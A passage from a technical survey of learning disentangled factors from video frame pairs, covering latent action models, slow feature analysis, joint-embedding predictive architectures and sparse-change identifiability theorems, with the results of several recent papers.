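A short list of codes does not guarantee that each code means the same thing everywhere. With two codes for two moves, code 1 could mean "left" when the paddle is in the left half of the screen and "right" when it is in the right half, with code 2 meaning the opposite. Schmidt and Jiang saw milder signs of this in the 16 video games they studied. In most games, the codes formed clusters that matched the true actions, but in BigFish each action had four clusters. They could translate codes into actions with fewer than 256 labelled steps, but adding more labels eventually stopped helping, probably because the same code stood for different actions in different situations.

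Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved when this cannot happen. The setting has a finite set of actions, and the earlier frame and the action together determine the later frame exactly. A good encoder must satisfy three requirements:

- **Determinism:** it always gives the same code for the same earlier frame and action.
- **Disentanglement:** the code depends only on the action, not on the earlier frame. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word, since it does not ask the code to separate several factors.
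- **Informativeness:** different actions get different codes.

The encoder outputs a probability for each code, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the entropy, or uncertainty, of these probabilities. The probabilities must change continuously with the frames, as must the forward model's output for any given code. The codebook must have at least as many entries as there are actions. Four assumptions about the data then secure the result:

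1. For any given action, a small change in the earlier frame causes only a small change in the later one.
2. Different actions from the same frame always lead to different later frames.
3. The frames in which a given action occurs form one connected region.
4. For any two actions, the regions in which they occur overlap.

Assumptions 1 and 2 ensure that a perfect solution exists, with no reconstruction error and no uncertainty. The encoder must then give every code a probability of 0 or 1, which makes it deterministic. Under assumption 3, a continuous path of frames in which the player moves left connects any two such frames. The probabilities change continuously along this path but can only be 0 or 1, so they stay constant, and "left" has the same code everywhere. Assumption 4 provides a frame from which both "left" and "right" occur. The two actions need different codes, because otherwise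 the forward model would have to produce two different later frames from the same input.

The assumptions are easy to violate. A paddle against the left wall stays put whether the player presses left or nothing, which breaks assumption 2. If the player uses "left" only near the two edges of the screen, assumption 3 fails and "left" can have different codes in the two regions. The code could also be constant if the player always made the same move from the same frame, because an unrestricted forward model could then learn to predict the move without the code.

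Lachapelle's result helps explain why lists of codes work well, since a continuous code could gradually change meaning. However, the result does not cover the usual codebook training, in which the encoder can jump between codes. Lachapelle suspects that these jumps can produce the inconsistent meanings that the theorem rules out. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) instead proves identifiability from videos of several demonstrators who behave differently, provided that the model is given each demonstrator's identity.

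### Changes that nobody controls

In real video, the earlier frame and the action do not determine the later frame, because people walk past, the light flickers, and the camera shakes. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied linear models trained only by reconstruction. They proved that if these uncontrolled changes vary in every direction of the observation space, any solution with the lowest possible error has a code that carries information about them.

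The proof compares two encoders that use the same forward model. The first outputs a code that ignores the uncontrolled part of the later frame. The forward model has no other information about this part, so its reconstruction contains the corresponding error. The second encoder outputs the code whose reconstruction is closest to the real later frame. This code includes uncontrolled changes and gives a lower error, so the first encoder was not optimal. However, including these changes leaves less room for the action in a code of limited size. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, actions became harder to read from the code as the uncontrolled state changed more often.

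To look for the same problem in a trained network, they used real recordings of a robot arm and edited copies in which a different, simulated robot makes the same movement. The encoder received the original earlier frame and the edited later frame. The forward model then combined the resulting code with the original earlier frame. If the code had described only the movement, the output would have shown the original robot in its new position. Instead, it looked like the edited frame, with the other robot.

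The output's similarity to the real later frame was 7.3 decibels lower than an ordinary reconstruction's, or about five times the squared error. Its similarity to the edited later frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than when all the model's input came from the edited video. Lee and colleagues conclude that the forward model copies the future frame from the code. The test shows that the code carries the robot's appearance, but copying is not the only explanation. The mixed pair shows one robot turning into another, so an accurate description of the change would also include the new robot.

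Applying the code to unrelated scenes is a better test of whether it describes the change or copies the later frame, because a copied frame would carry over its original surroundings. *CLAW* (2026) bases its leakage score on this test. It compares each model with an ideal predictor that always predicts the next frame correctly, and with an extreme case in which the "code" is the entire later frame.

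Lee and colleagues tested three remedies on the robot recordings. The first adds a small training task, predicting the robot's recorded actions from the code with a linear readout. The second uses two recordings of the same movement in different surroundings and trains the forward model to rebuild one with the code from the other, so only changes that both recordings share are useful. The third replaces pixels with features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that is less sensitive to backgrounds.

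| Training | Unexplained movement | Leakage in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.419 | +0.69 |
| With recorded actions | 0.120 | −3.95 |
| With paired recordings | 0.359 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 |

The middle column gives the share of variance in the robot hand's movement that a linear readout of the code fails to explain. The leakage is the output's similarity to the edited later frame minus its similarity to the real one, so a negative number means the model drew the right robot. Averaged over five training runs, all three remedies removed the measured leakage. Recorded actions had by far the largest effect on the movement score, but partly because that model trained on the quantity being measured. Paired recordings require a second version of every movement, which ordinary video does not provide. DINOv2 features need neither recorded actions nor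 paired recordings, but they left almost a third of the variance in movement unexplained.

The remedies also helped in a simulated running task with changing colours and camera angles. They raised the normalised score from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, which is still poor.

In robotics, changes the robot doesn't control, such as a moving background, are noise. But when the goal is to separate the causes of an image, the moving background is another factor, and removing it makes the code invariant to the background instead of disentangled.

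### Giving each kind of change its own part of the code

*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps different kinds of change but is designed to encode them in different parts of the code. Its Group-Disentangled Latent Action Model divides the latent action into four groups of 32 numbers. Each group has its own penalty on information, so it cannot use the others' capacity. Each also has its own mask, which determines where in the image the group can influence the prediction. The masks start closed and open only where a group reduces the error.

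Four further penalties separate the groups. One discourages any two groups from pointing in similar directions, and two keep the codes and masks small. The last keeps one group, intended for slowly changing appearance, at right angles to the other three. Yang and colleagues also block copying by occasionally giving the forward model the later frame's features in place of the earlier ones. Without this step, the code contained 1.06 bits of information about the robot's actions instead of 1.24.

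The evaluation of GDLAM used held-out robot videos with seven known factors (six components of the hand's movement and the state of the gripper). The main measure, DCI, fits a predictor for each factor and checks whether each component of the code matters for only one factor. GDLAM scored 0.88 out of 1, and the best of five models with an undivided code scored 0.60. On the mutual information gap, the scores were 0.68 and 0.37. GDLAM's DCI was 0.48 with a single group, 0.69 with two and 0.85 with eight. The gain therefore seems to come from the division into groups and its penalties, not from the rest of the network.

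To test whether one group can change without disturbing the others, Yang and colleagues added noise to a single group and measured how much the predicted features changed inside each group's mask. The average response was 0.91 in the group's own region and 0.05 in the others, compared with 0.68 and 0.24 for the best undivided model. The leakage into other regions was therefore about a fifth of that model's, though Yang and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude lower than any competitor's. The comparison is also rather unfair, since the undivided models have no groups and the test just cut their codes in half.

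The low leakage means that changing one group has little effect on the others' regions. But the masks make this easier to achieve, because two groups that control different corners of the image will hardly disturb each other, whatever they encode. Masks could not separate a change in lighting across a whole face from a turn of the head, because both affect the same pixels. Another test avoids this problem by predicting each group's code from the other three. The prediction explained 14 percent of the variance, compared with 47 percent for the halves of the best undivided code, so the groups hold mostly different information.

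It is less clear what that information is. There are seven factors but only four groups, so each factor cannot have its own group, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a group need not correspond to anything a person would name. It is also somewhat unclear which penalties matter, because two of their tables disagree. Without the penalty that separates slow appearance from movement, DCI is 0.64 in one table and 0.83 in the other. Without the penalty on similar directions, it is 0.61 in both, so there is stronger evidence that this penalty causes the gain.

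Yang and colleagues then used the codes to pretrain a policy for a real two-armed robot and tested it on eight desk tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The policy succeeded in 53.1 percent of attempts, compared with 48.8 percent for the best undivided code and 43.1 percent without latent actions. The lead over the undivided code is seven attempts out of 160, which could easily be chance. In a simulated test of four tasks, the lead was larger, with 66.7 percent compared with 57.3 percent.

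## Slowness: features that change little between frames

The gate of 2016 and the latent action use a frame pair to find what changed, but a much older idea uses it to find what barely changed. If the head in the video turns by one degree between two frames, a pixel at the edge of the cheek may switch from skin to dark background, and pixels on a striped scarf may flip between light and dark, yet the head's angle is almost the same. Because pixels can change abruptly even when their causes change slowly, a slowly changing number that an encoder computes from each frame may well track one of those causes. Wiskott (2003) credits an early description of this principle to Hinton in 1989 and lists a series of models that other researchers built on it from 1991 onwards.

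### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned the principle into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly within a chosen family of functions. For a frame x and the next frame x′, the method looks for functions y₁, y₂ and so on, each computed from a single frame, that minimise the average squared change

E[(yⱼ(x′) − yⱼ(x))²].

Three constraints rule out features that are slow but useless. Each feature must have an average square of one, because otherwise the method could reduce its change by scaling it down. Dividing a feature by 10, for example, divides its squared change by 100. Each feature must also have a mean of zero, because a feature that equals 1 in every frame never changes and still has an average square of one. Finally, the features must be uncorrelated, or all of them could be copies of the slowest one.

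Under these constraints, multiplying out the square in the objective gives 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a feature's values in successive frames. The slowest feature is therefore the one with the highest frame-to-frame correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.9 means an average squared change of 0.2.

Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026) set out the computation in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, and it takes only a few lines of linear algebra. They first whiten the data, which means subtracting the mean and rescaling so that every direction has variance one and no two directions are correlated. Then they take the differences between successive frames and find the directions in which these differences vary least. Without whitening, a direction could look slow only because its values are small. This procedure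 can find only weighted sums of its inputs, which for raw images are weighted sums of pixels, so Wiskott and Sejnowski first added nonlinear functions of the input.

Slowness can pick out individual factors if they change at different speeds. Suppose the lamp's direction has a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.95 and the head's pose has one of 0.85. The 45-degree turn that single images cannot rule out blends them into two components, each with a correlation of 0.90. Each blend has a squared change of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the lamp and 0.3 for the head. A method that looks for the single slowest feature therefore finds the lamp rather than a blend. But the squared changes add up to 0.4 in both codes, so a method that only minimises their sum cannot distinguish the two.

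In early experiments with simple one-dimensional objects, Wiskott and Sejnowski found that the same network could learn to ignore an object's position, size, rotation, contrast or, to a lesser degree, illumination. Which of these it learned to ignore depended only on the training sequences. After training on a few objects, it generalised to new ones. However, the network learned invariances rather than disentangled factors, and it performed worse when it had to learn several invariances at once.

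### Matching codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of current models, have nearly the same objective. A JEPA encodes both frames of a pair, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the later frame's code from the earlier frame's code. The training error is the difference between the estimated code and the later frame's actual code. Because no decoder has to reconstruct the image, the encoder can leave out details such as swaying leaves.

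The encoder could also discard all information and output the same code for every frame, which would make the code perfectly predictable. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a penalty on the distribution of the codes. VICReg (2021) penalizes components that vary too little or are correlated. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian by comparing the two distributions along many random directions.

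*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a form of LeJEPA without the predictor. The encoder minimises the average squared distance between the codes of the two frames, subject to the codes following a standard Gaussian distribution. This distribution has zero mean, unit variance and uncorrelated components, which are the three constraints of slow feature analysis, and both methods minimise the same quantity. The Gaussian condition is somewhat stricter than those constraints. LeJEPA also trains a whole network for all components together, whereas slow feature analysis combined fixed functions and ranked the results. Models that keep the predictor differ more from slow feature analysis, because their features may change quickly as long as they change predictably.

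### What slowness recovers in a Gaussian world

Klindt and colleagues assume that n hidden factors z produce each frame through an unknown drawing process. The factors are independent of one another, both in their values and in their steps. They have the same distribution in the earlier frame as in the later one. Each later value is a function of the earlier value plus noise, and the noise does not depend on where the factor currently is. For the main theorem the factors are also standard Gaussians, which fixes the form of the transition:

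z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the frame-to-frame correlation, which has to be the same for every factor. With ρ = 0.9, a lamp at 1.0 will on average be at 0.9 in the next frame, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The variance stays at one because the previous value contributes 0.81 and the noise contributes 0.19.

By the theorem, if the code has exactly n components and satisfies the Gaussian condition, its average squared change is at least 2(1 − ρ)n. The only codes that reach this minimum have the form y = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The drawing process can be arbitrarily nonlinear, provided that an encoder can undo it.

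The proof depends on how quickly different functions of a factor lose their correlation between frames. The factor itself has a correlation of ρ = 0.9. If its value is z in the first frame, the transition formula gives its square an average value of ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) in the later frame. Subtracting 1, so that the quadratic feature has mean zero, leaves ρ²(z² − 1), so this feature has a correlation of ρ², or 0.81. Similarly, a suitable cubic feature has a correlation of ρ³, and the product of two different factors has a correlation of ρ × ρ, again 0.81.

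Any feature with finite variance is a sum of such pieces, called Hermite polynomials, and pieces of different degree are uncorrelated across the two frames. A feature's correlation is therefore an average of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, weighted by the variance in each piece. A feature with 70 percent of its variance in the linear piece and 30 percent in the quadratic piece has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.873.

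| Feature | Frame-to-frame correlation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 70 percent linear, 30 percent quadratic | 0.873 | 0.254 |
| Quadratic, or a product of two factors | 0.810 | 0.380 |
| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.542 |

Any distortion lowers the average, so the best code is linear. Since its components must also be uncorrelated and have variance one, only rotations and reflections remain. Klindt and colleagues checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard background results.

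This is much more than single images can offer, but it does not yet disentangle the factors, because the rotation ambiguity remains. When every factor has the same correlation ρ, each component of the rotated lamp-and-head code has it too, so the rotated code reaches the same minimum as the separate one. To find the individual axes, a method needs steps whose distribution depends on direction, such as steps that are mostly tiny and occasionally large.

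The rotation is harmless for some purposes. A robot planner that picks actions by the distance between the predicted code and the code of a goal image will pick the same actions in a rotated code, because rotations preserve distances. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any planning objective that a rotation leaves unchanged. The rotation is still a problem for someone who wants to relight a face without turning it.

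### Imperfect training, other distributions and unequal speeds

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so a third theorem bounds the error. Let δ be the amount by which the average squared change exceeds the best possible value for a linear code of the same variance. Let ε measure how far the code's covariance matrix is from that of uncorrelated components with variance one. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

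E‖y − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

The denominator is the increase in loss for each unit of variance that moves from the linear to the quadratic piece. At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.38 − 0.20 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so an excess loss of 0.018 allows at most 0.1 units of nonlinear variance. With perfect whitening, the bound is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, which is small beside the total variance of 2 for two factors. If the frames are so close together that ρ = 0.99, the increase per unit falls to about 0.02 and the same excess loss gives a bound of 1.74. This guarantees almost nothing, so pairs of nearly identical frames provide little evidence against a distorted code.

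Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among all worlds with independent factors, a stable distribution and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the factors are Gaussian. For any other distribution the slowest function of a factor still rises or falls steadily with it, but along a curve. The proof works backwards from a straight line. If p is the factor's density, K the strength of the noise and λ the speed of the feature, a linear feature can be slowest only if

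K (log p)′(z) = −λz.

Integrating gives log p(z) = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, so p(z) is a bell curve. A lamp that wanders at random between two stops and spends equal time everywhere gives a different result. Its slowest feature is half a cosine wave, which flattens near the stops, so a movement there changes the code less than the same movement in the middle.

The new theorem shows that Gaussian factors can be recovered up to a rotation. This is consistent with the failure of classical ICA on Gaussian factors, because ICA is meant to find the individual axes.

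The requirement of equal speeds also matters. In a two-component code with the lamp at 0.95 and the head at 0.85 again, the quadratic lamp feature has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90, which is higher than the head's. A code made of the lamp and its square has a total squared change of about 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the lamp and the head. It also satisfies the constraints of slow feature analysis, though not the stricter Gaussian condition, so slow feature analysis leaves the head out of the code. For Gaussian factors, this replacement happens once the fastest factor changes more than twice as fast as the slowest, and Klindt and colleagues saw it in trained networks.

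A method that extracts all factors simultaneously can lose one when their speeds differ. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott avoided this problem in 2014 by extracting factors one at a time and removing every function of each factor before looking for the next. If all speeds differ, their method identifies the individual factors, with no rotation left undetermined. In practice, errors accumulate from one factor to the next, and Klindt and colleagues describe the method as fragile and limited to about six factors.

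### Testing the theorem

The largest test used artificial data with between 2 and 1,024 Gaussian factors. Klindt and colleagues scrambled the factors with an invertible network and trained an encoder on pairs with ρ = 0.95. At 1,024 factors, a linear readout of the learned code explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the factors, compared with 76 percent for a readout of the scrambled data. The VICReg penalty did just as well. InfoNCE, a method that pushes the codes of unrelated samples apart, reached only 72 percent, less than the scrambled data gave, because one of its settings did not suit so many dimensions.

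These results show that training can find the optimum, but the conditions were very favourable. The inputs were not images, fresh data was unlimited, and the encoder's design mirrored the scrambling network, so an exact solution was always possible. In further tests on two factors, linear recovery was best when the factors were Gaussian and declined for distributions with heavier or lighter tails, as the converse predicts.

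A harder test used a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and a wrist. The encoder saw only 64 by 64 pixel pictures of the arm. In one condition, the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian transition formula and rendered each pair. R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99, where a joint typically moves by about 8 degrees between the two pictures. In the other condition, the pairs came from 10,000 recordings of a trained policy, a controller that had learned to move the arm to a target. The table gives results for several gaps between the two frames. A negative R² means the readout did worse than always guessing the average.

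| Gap in frames | Shoulder and wrist correlation | R² of code from angles | R² of shoulder from code | R² of wrist from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 and 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.997 and 0.991 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 and 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 and 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 and 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Predicting the code from the joint angles never gave an R² above 0.50, but predicting each angle from the code gave an R² of about 0.8 at a gap of eight frames. At that gap, the code contains much of the information about both angles but is far from a rotated copy of them. With neighbouring frames, a linear readout can recover nothing about the wrist from the code.

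The policy's data break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Under the policy, the wrist is most often near one of two positions, so its angles form two clusters instead of a bell curve. The shoulder can turn all the way round, and 13.6 percent of its recorded angles lie beyond half a turn, so the same picture can have two different recorded angles. The joints also move at different speeds. At a gap of four frames, a quadratic feature of a Gaussian shoulder would have a correlation of 0.997², or 0.994, which is higher than the wrist's 0.991. At 16 frames it would have a correlation of 0.962, just below the wrist's 0.963, and the wrist is much easier to recover at that gap. This agreement is suggestive, but the experiment changed everything at once, so it cannot show which violation made recovery worse.

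Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk. A robot can explore this way, but ordinary video can't be collected like this because whoever records it doesn't control how the people and objects move.

### When the slowest feature is the background

The main objection to slowness is that what changes most slowly in a video may be the least interesting. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) made videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. Joint-embedding models encoded the dot's position but not the noise when the noise changed in every frame. They failed to encode the dot when the noise stayed fixed within each video and differed only between videos, even with a million training videos and separately tuned settings.

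They explain the failure by describing a solution with zero loss, in which the encoder copies the background noise into the code and the predictor passes the code on unchanged. The prediction is always right because the background never changes within a video. The penalties against collapse are also zero, because the code varies from video to video and its components are uncorrelated, like the noise itself. Encoding the dot could therefore only add error. Models that reconstruct the pixels still worked with fixed noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, since leaving out the dot makes the reconstruction visibly wrong.

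A large code does not solve the problem. Sobal and colleagues also tested the models on three dots, one that moved according to a recorded action, one that moved unpredictably and one that stayed still. The stationary dot has only two coordinates and the code had 512 components, but the joint-embedding models still captured little about the dot whose motion was predictable from the actions. A likely reason is that every function of an unchanging factor is also unchanging, so two fixed coordinates can supply any number of perfectly slow features. The table gives the error in each dot's position as a fraction of the picture's width.

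| Training | Controlled dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| Joint embedding with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Rebuilding pixels | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Predicting the action from two codes | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Action prediction has the opposite weakness. It captures what the actions move but drops the stationary dot, which carries no information about the actions. Only the pixel model kept both the dot and what the actions move.

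Newer models have the same weakness. Bui and colleagues reproduced the fixed-noise failure in LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding model from 2026 that uses LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel on a version of the video game Pong and measured errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, the model's code gave an error of 0.003 for the slowly changing score, 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. An untrained network had an error of only 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that was there at the start. This failure was not visible in the training loss. Better settings reduced the ball's error to 0.163 in Pong but hardly helped in a more complicated golf game.

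### Making the code record movement

To address the problem, Karmann and colleagues subtract the earlier frame from the later one, which cancels any fixed background, and encode the result with a separate network. Another network must predict this encoded difference from the codes of the two original frames, which it can do only if those codes contain information about whatever moved. A Gaussian penalty on the encoded differences keeps them from collapsing too. The ordinary penalty on the frame codes remains, so the codes still include slow features.

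With the same settings for all three test games, every object's error stayed below 0.1. The average error was 0.004 in Pong, 0.021 in a jumping game and 0.061 in the golf game, compared with 0.658, 0.394 and 0.763 for the plain model. The readouts were flexible neural networks, so the low errors show only that the code contains the information, not that each object has its own component.

The researchers also tested planning on four simulated control tasks, using a background picture of wood grain that stayed fixed within each attempt. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

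| Training | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LeWorldModel | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| With action prediction | 77.2 | 59.3 |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| MotionJEPA with action prediction | 86.4 | 71.6 |

Action prediction achieves most of the same gain over the plain model, but training the encoder this way requires a record of the actions, which ordinary video lacks. MotionJEPA's extra penalty requires only the frames. Subtraction cancels the background only while the camera and the light stay still. If the camera pans, the whole background appears in the difference image, and these tests did not cover that case.

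*CF-JEPA* (2026) instead divides the code into a part for what the actions control and a part for everything else, so that the second part can represent distracting objects. It did not collapse in any of the tested configurations with added distractors.

Too little slowness also causes problems. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that keep whatever is easiest to predict from the current state and the action. Such a model may leave out a block that the robot is supposed to push. The block is still most of the time and moves only when touched, so the action explains little of its movement. In a small linear simulation with too few components to represent everything, the paper's basic method left out the object in about half of the runs.

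Their remedy applies slowness to a small, fixed part of the code. For this part, b, they add the penalty

E‖b′ − b‖² / (2 Var(b)),

where Var(b) is the total variance of its components. Dividing by the variance has the same purpose as the unit-variance constraint of slow feature analysis, because shrinking the numbers no longer lowers the penalty. The rest of the code may change freely. The predictor also copies the current code by default and learns only the change, so a resting block costs nothing to predict. Ren and colleagues report that the full method keeps the slow objects and had the highest planning success in the hard settings of five control tasks.

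Bui and colleagues instead applied slow feature analysis to models that were already trained. They whitened the codes of two million frames and kept the 42 slowest directions. In two models trained from scratch, one on images and one on 3D point clouds, this slow part still contained the state of the objects but less information about the position of the robot's hand. This is useful when a planner compares a predicted outcome with a goal image. In one example, an action that matched the arm's pose to the goal image but left the cube in place scored better with the full code, while the action that grasped the cube scored better with the slow part.

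Across 15 combinations of task and controller, choosing among eight candidate actions by slow distance raised average success from 69.5 to 76.7 percent. It helped in 14 combinations and hurt in none. Using the full code instead raised average success by only 1.3 points. With a model built on pretrained DINOv2 features, slow distance lowered success by 8.5 points. The slow directions were useful where the scene's objects were slow and the robot was fast, which depends on the encoder as well as the video.

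These models may keep a feature that is not slow if it helps predict other features. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light that changes at random next to a cyclist who obeys it. The light's next colour is unpredictable, so keeping it adds error. But its current colour helps predict whether the cyclist will ride or stop, so dropping it adds error too. The paper proves that, among the sets of features that fit into the code, an ideally trained model selects the one whose current values jointly carry the most information about that same set's next values. In the paper's experiments, a random feature like the light's colour became easier to read from the code as it became more useful for predicting other features. When the factors evolve independently, as in the Gaussian theorem, the features can still be ranked one by one. The selection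 rule also still favours a fixed background, since its current values completely determine its next ones.

### Speed is not visible in one frame

A ball in free flight can have a nearly constant velocity while its position changes quickly. Its velocity is then a very slow feature of the video, but an encoder that sees one frame at a time cannot find it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Frozen in a Frame*. A renderer without motion blur draws a scene from the positions of its objects alone, so a code computed from one frame depends only on those positions. Two scenes with the same positions and opposite velocities therefore produce the same frame and the same code, regardless of how large the network is or how long it is trained.

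This does not contradict the theorem about Gaussian factors, which assumes that every factor is visible in a single frame. But the theorem cannot cover velocity, because velocity affects how a video continues, not how one image looks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined four released versions of LeWorldModel, each trained on a different control task. Linear readouts recovered positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but recovered velocity no better than chance. Readouts that received the codes of two or three successive frames also failed to recover velocity. The proof does not explain this failure, since positions at two times determine an average velocity. Perhaps the errors in the position readout, though small, are as large as the movement between neighbouring frames, so subtracting one position from another leaves mostly error.

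TI-JEPA computes a position code from each frame and a motion code from the differences between successive position codes. The network that turns differences into motion has no constant term, so a repeated frame gives a motion code of exactly zero. The model predicts the next position and motion codes together. The researchers tested it on tasks in which an object has to stop at a goal, not just pass through it. Compared with a single-frame model with the same memory, TI-JEPA reduced the final distance from the goal by 55 percent for a pendulum and 64 percent for a pole balanced on a cart.

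The gain was smaller with pixel input from PushT, a benchmark in which a robot pushes a block. With three frames as input, the R² for the block's velocity rose from 0.101 to 0.294, and for the robot's velocity from 0.038 to 0.396. When two scenes differed only in the direction of movement, TI-JEPA predicted the right direction in 65 percent of cases, compared with exactly 50 percent for the single-frame model. TI-JEPA did not improve results on the PushT stopping task.

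## Pairs in which only some factors change

Slowness limits how far factors move between frames, whereas sparse change limits how many of them move. In its strict form, some factors have exactly the same value in both frames, and the others take new values unrelated to their old ones. Switching on a lamp brightens nearly every pixel, so the change is large, but it is sparse because the head, expression and camera stay the same. If the daylight fades slightly while the head turns by half a degree and the camera drifts, the change is small but dense. A slowness penalty is large for the lamp change and small for the combined small changes, but strict sparse change allows only the lamp change.

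In 2020, Locatello and colleagues based a theorem and a training method on the assumption that only some factors change between two frames. Their scenes have d factors, of which k change. To make a pair, they draw all d factors independently and render the earlier frame. They then choose k factors at random, redraw them from the same distributions, keep the rest, and render the later frame. The learner receives only the two images, with no label for what changed.

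### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has four premises:

1. The factors are independent and have continuous distributions. A redrawn factor then has zero probability of landing on its old value. With only three possible shapes, in contrast, a redrawn shape could be the same one a third of the time.
2. Rendering is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so every image determines the values of all its factors. An object hidden behind another would violate this.
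3. The number k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
4. For every factor, two independent draws of the shared set have a positive chance of overlapping in that factor and no other.

Any model that satisfies the same assumptions and exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs must be disentangled. Each of its components is an invertible function of one factor, so only the order and scale of the factors are undetermined. The impossibility theorem for single images does not apply to pairs in which only some factors change.

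An example with three factors shows how the proof works. Suppose the lamp, the pose and the expression can change, but only one of them changes in each pair. A code that fits the data must have two components that stay equal in each pair. Those two components cannot depend on the factor that changed, or they would have changed too.

| What changes | Shared factors | Components that stay equal |
|---|---|---|
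| Expression | Lamp and pose | 1 and 2 |
| Pose | Lamp and expression | 1 and 3 |
| Lamp | Pose and expression | 2 and 3 |

Component 1 stays equal when the expression changes and when the pose changes, so it can depend only on the lamp. By the same reasoning, component 2 depends only on the pose and component 3 only on the expression. If only the expression changed in every pair, components 1 and 2 could still be any mixture of lamp and pose. If k, the number of factors that change, is known to be 1, the learner can also reject any code in which two components change, such as one that stores the sum and difference of two factors.

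### One change among many factors

The overlap premise is more restrictive than it looks. Each shared set leaves out k factors, so two of them together leave out at most 2k and overlap in at least d − 2k. An overlap of exactly one factor therefore requires

d − 2k ≤ 1, or k ≥ (d − 1)/2.

The theorem requires at least one factor to change per pair when there are three factors, two when there are five, and ten when there are 20. As stated, it therefore doesn't cover the sparsest pairs, in which only one of many factors changes. The proof in the appendix uses the same premise and doesn't treat small k separately. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), repeats the premise unchanged.

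The gap is fairly easy to close, because the argument also works with more than two shared sets at a time. For example, a scene may have five factors that change one at a time: the pose, the expression, the camera height, the background and the lamp. When the pose changes, four components of the code stay equal, so none of those four can depend on the pose. The same holds for the expression, the camera height and the background. Each of these factors must have its own changing component, because if two shared one, the other four components would depend on only three factors, and the code would no longer determine the image. This leaves exactly one component that stays equal through all four kinds of change, and it can depend only on the lamp. Single changes are therefore enough for any number of factors, provided that every factor changes in some of the pairs.

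Other papers have extended or reused this premise. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) adapts the proof to prediction tasks that each depend on a few factors, and also covers cases where two sets differ by a single factor. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires two sets of active concepts to share exactly one concept, which is easier to satisfy there because each set is small.

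In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) proved a result directly for single changes. They assume that every scene undergoes the same unknown shifts, such as "ball 1 moves right by a fixed amount", and that each shift affects one factor. The encoder must find a code in which each shift adds a constant to one component. This recovers the factors up to order, scale and offset, even when they are correlated. However, each shift must have the same size in every scene, or at least within each small neighbourhood of similar scenes.

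On rendered pictures of two to four balls, the MCC was between 97.5 and 99.4 percent when one coordinate moved at a time. When two coordinates moved together, separating the factors again depended on overlaps, here between the sets of factors that changed. For four factors, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} isolate every factor, because each factor is the only one that two of the sets have in common. With two balls, the MCC was 71 percent for a small set of joint moves and 86 percent when all pairs of coordinates could move.

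### Finding the shared components

In practice, nobody tells the learner how many factors changed. The training method of Locatello and colleagues, the adaptive group variational autoencoder (Ada-GVAE), estimates this separately for each pair. For each component i, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence δᵢ between the encoder's distributions for the two frames and sets a threshold halfway between the extremes:

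τ = (max δᵢ + min δᵢ)/2.

If a component's distributions for the two frames differ by less than a threshold, the method treats that component as shared and replaces both distributions with their average. The other components keep a separate distribution for each frame. The decoder then reconstructs both frames, and training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors and the usual penalty on each code.

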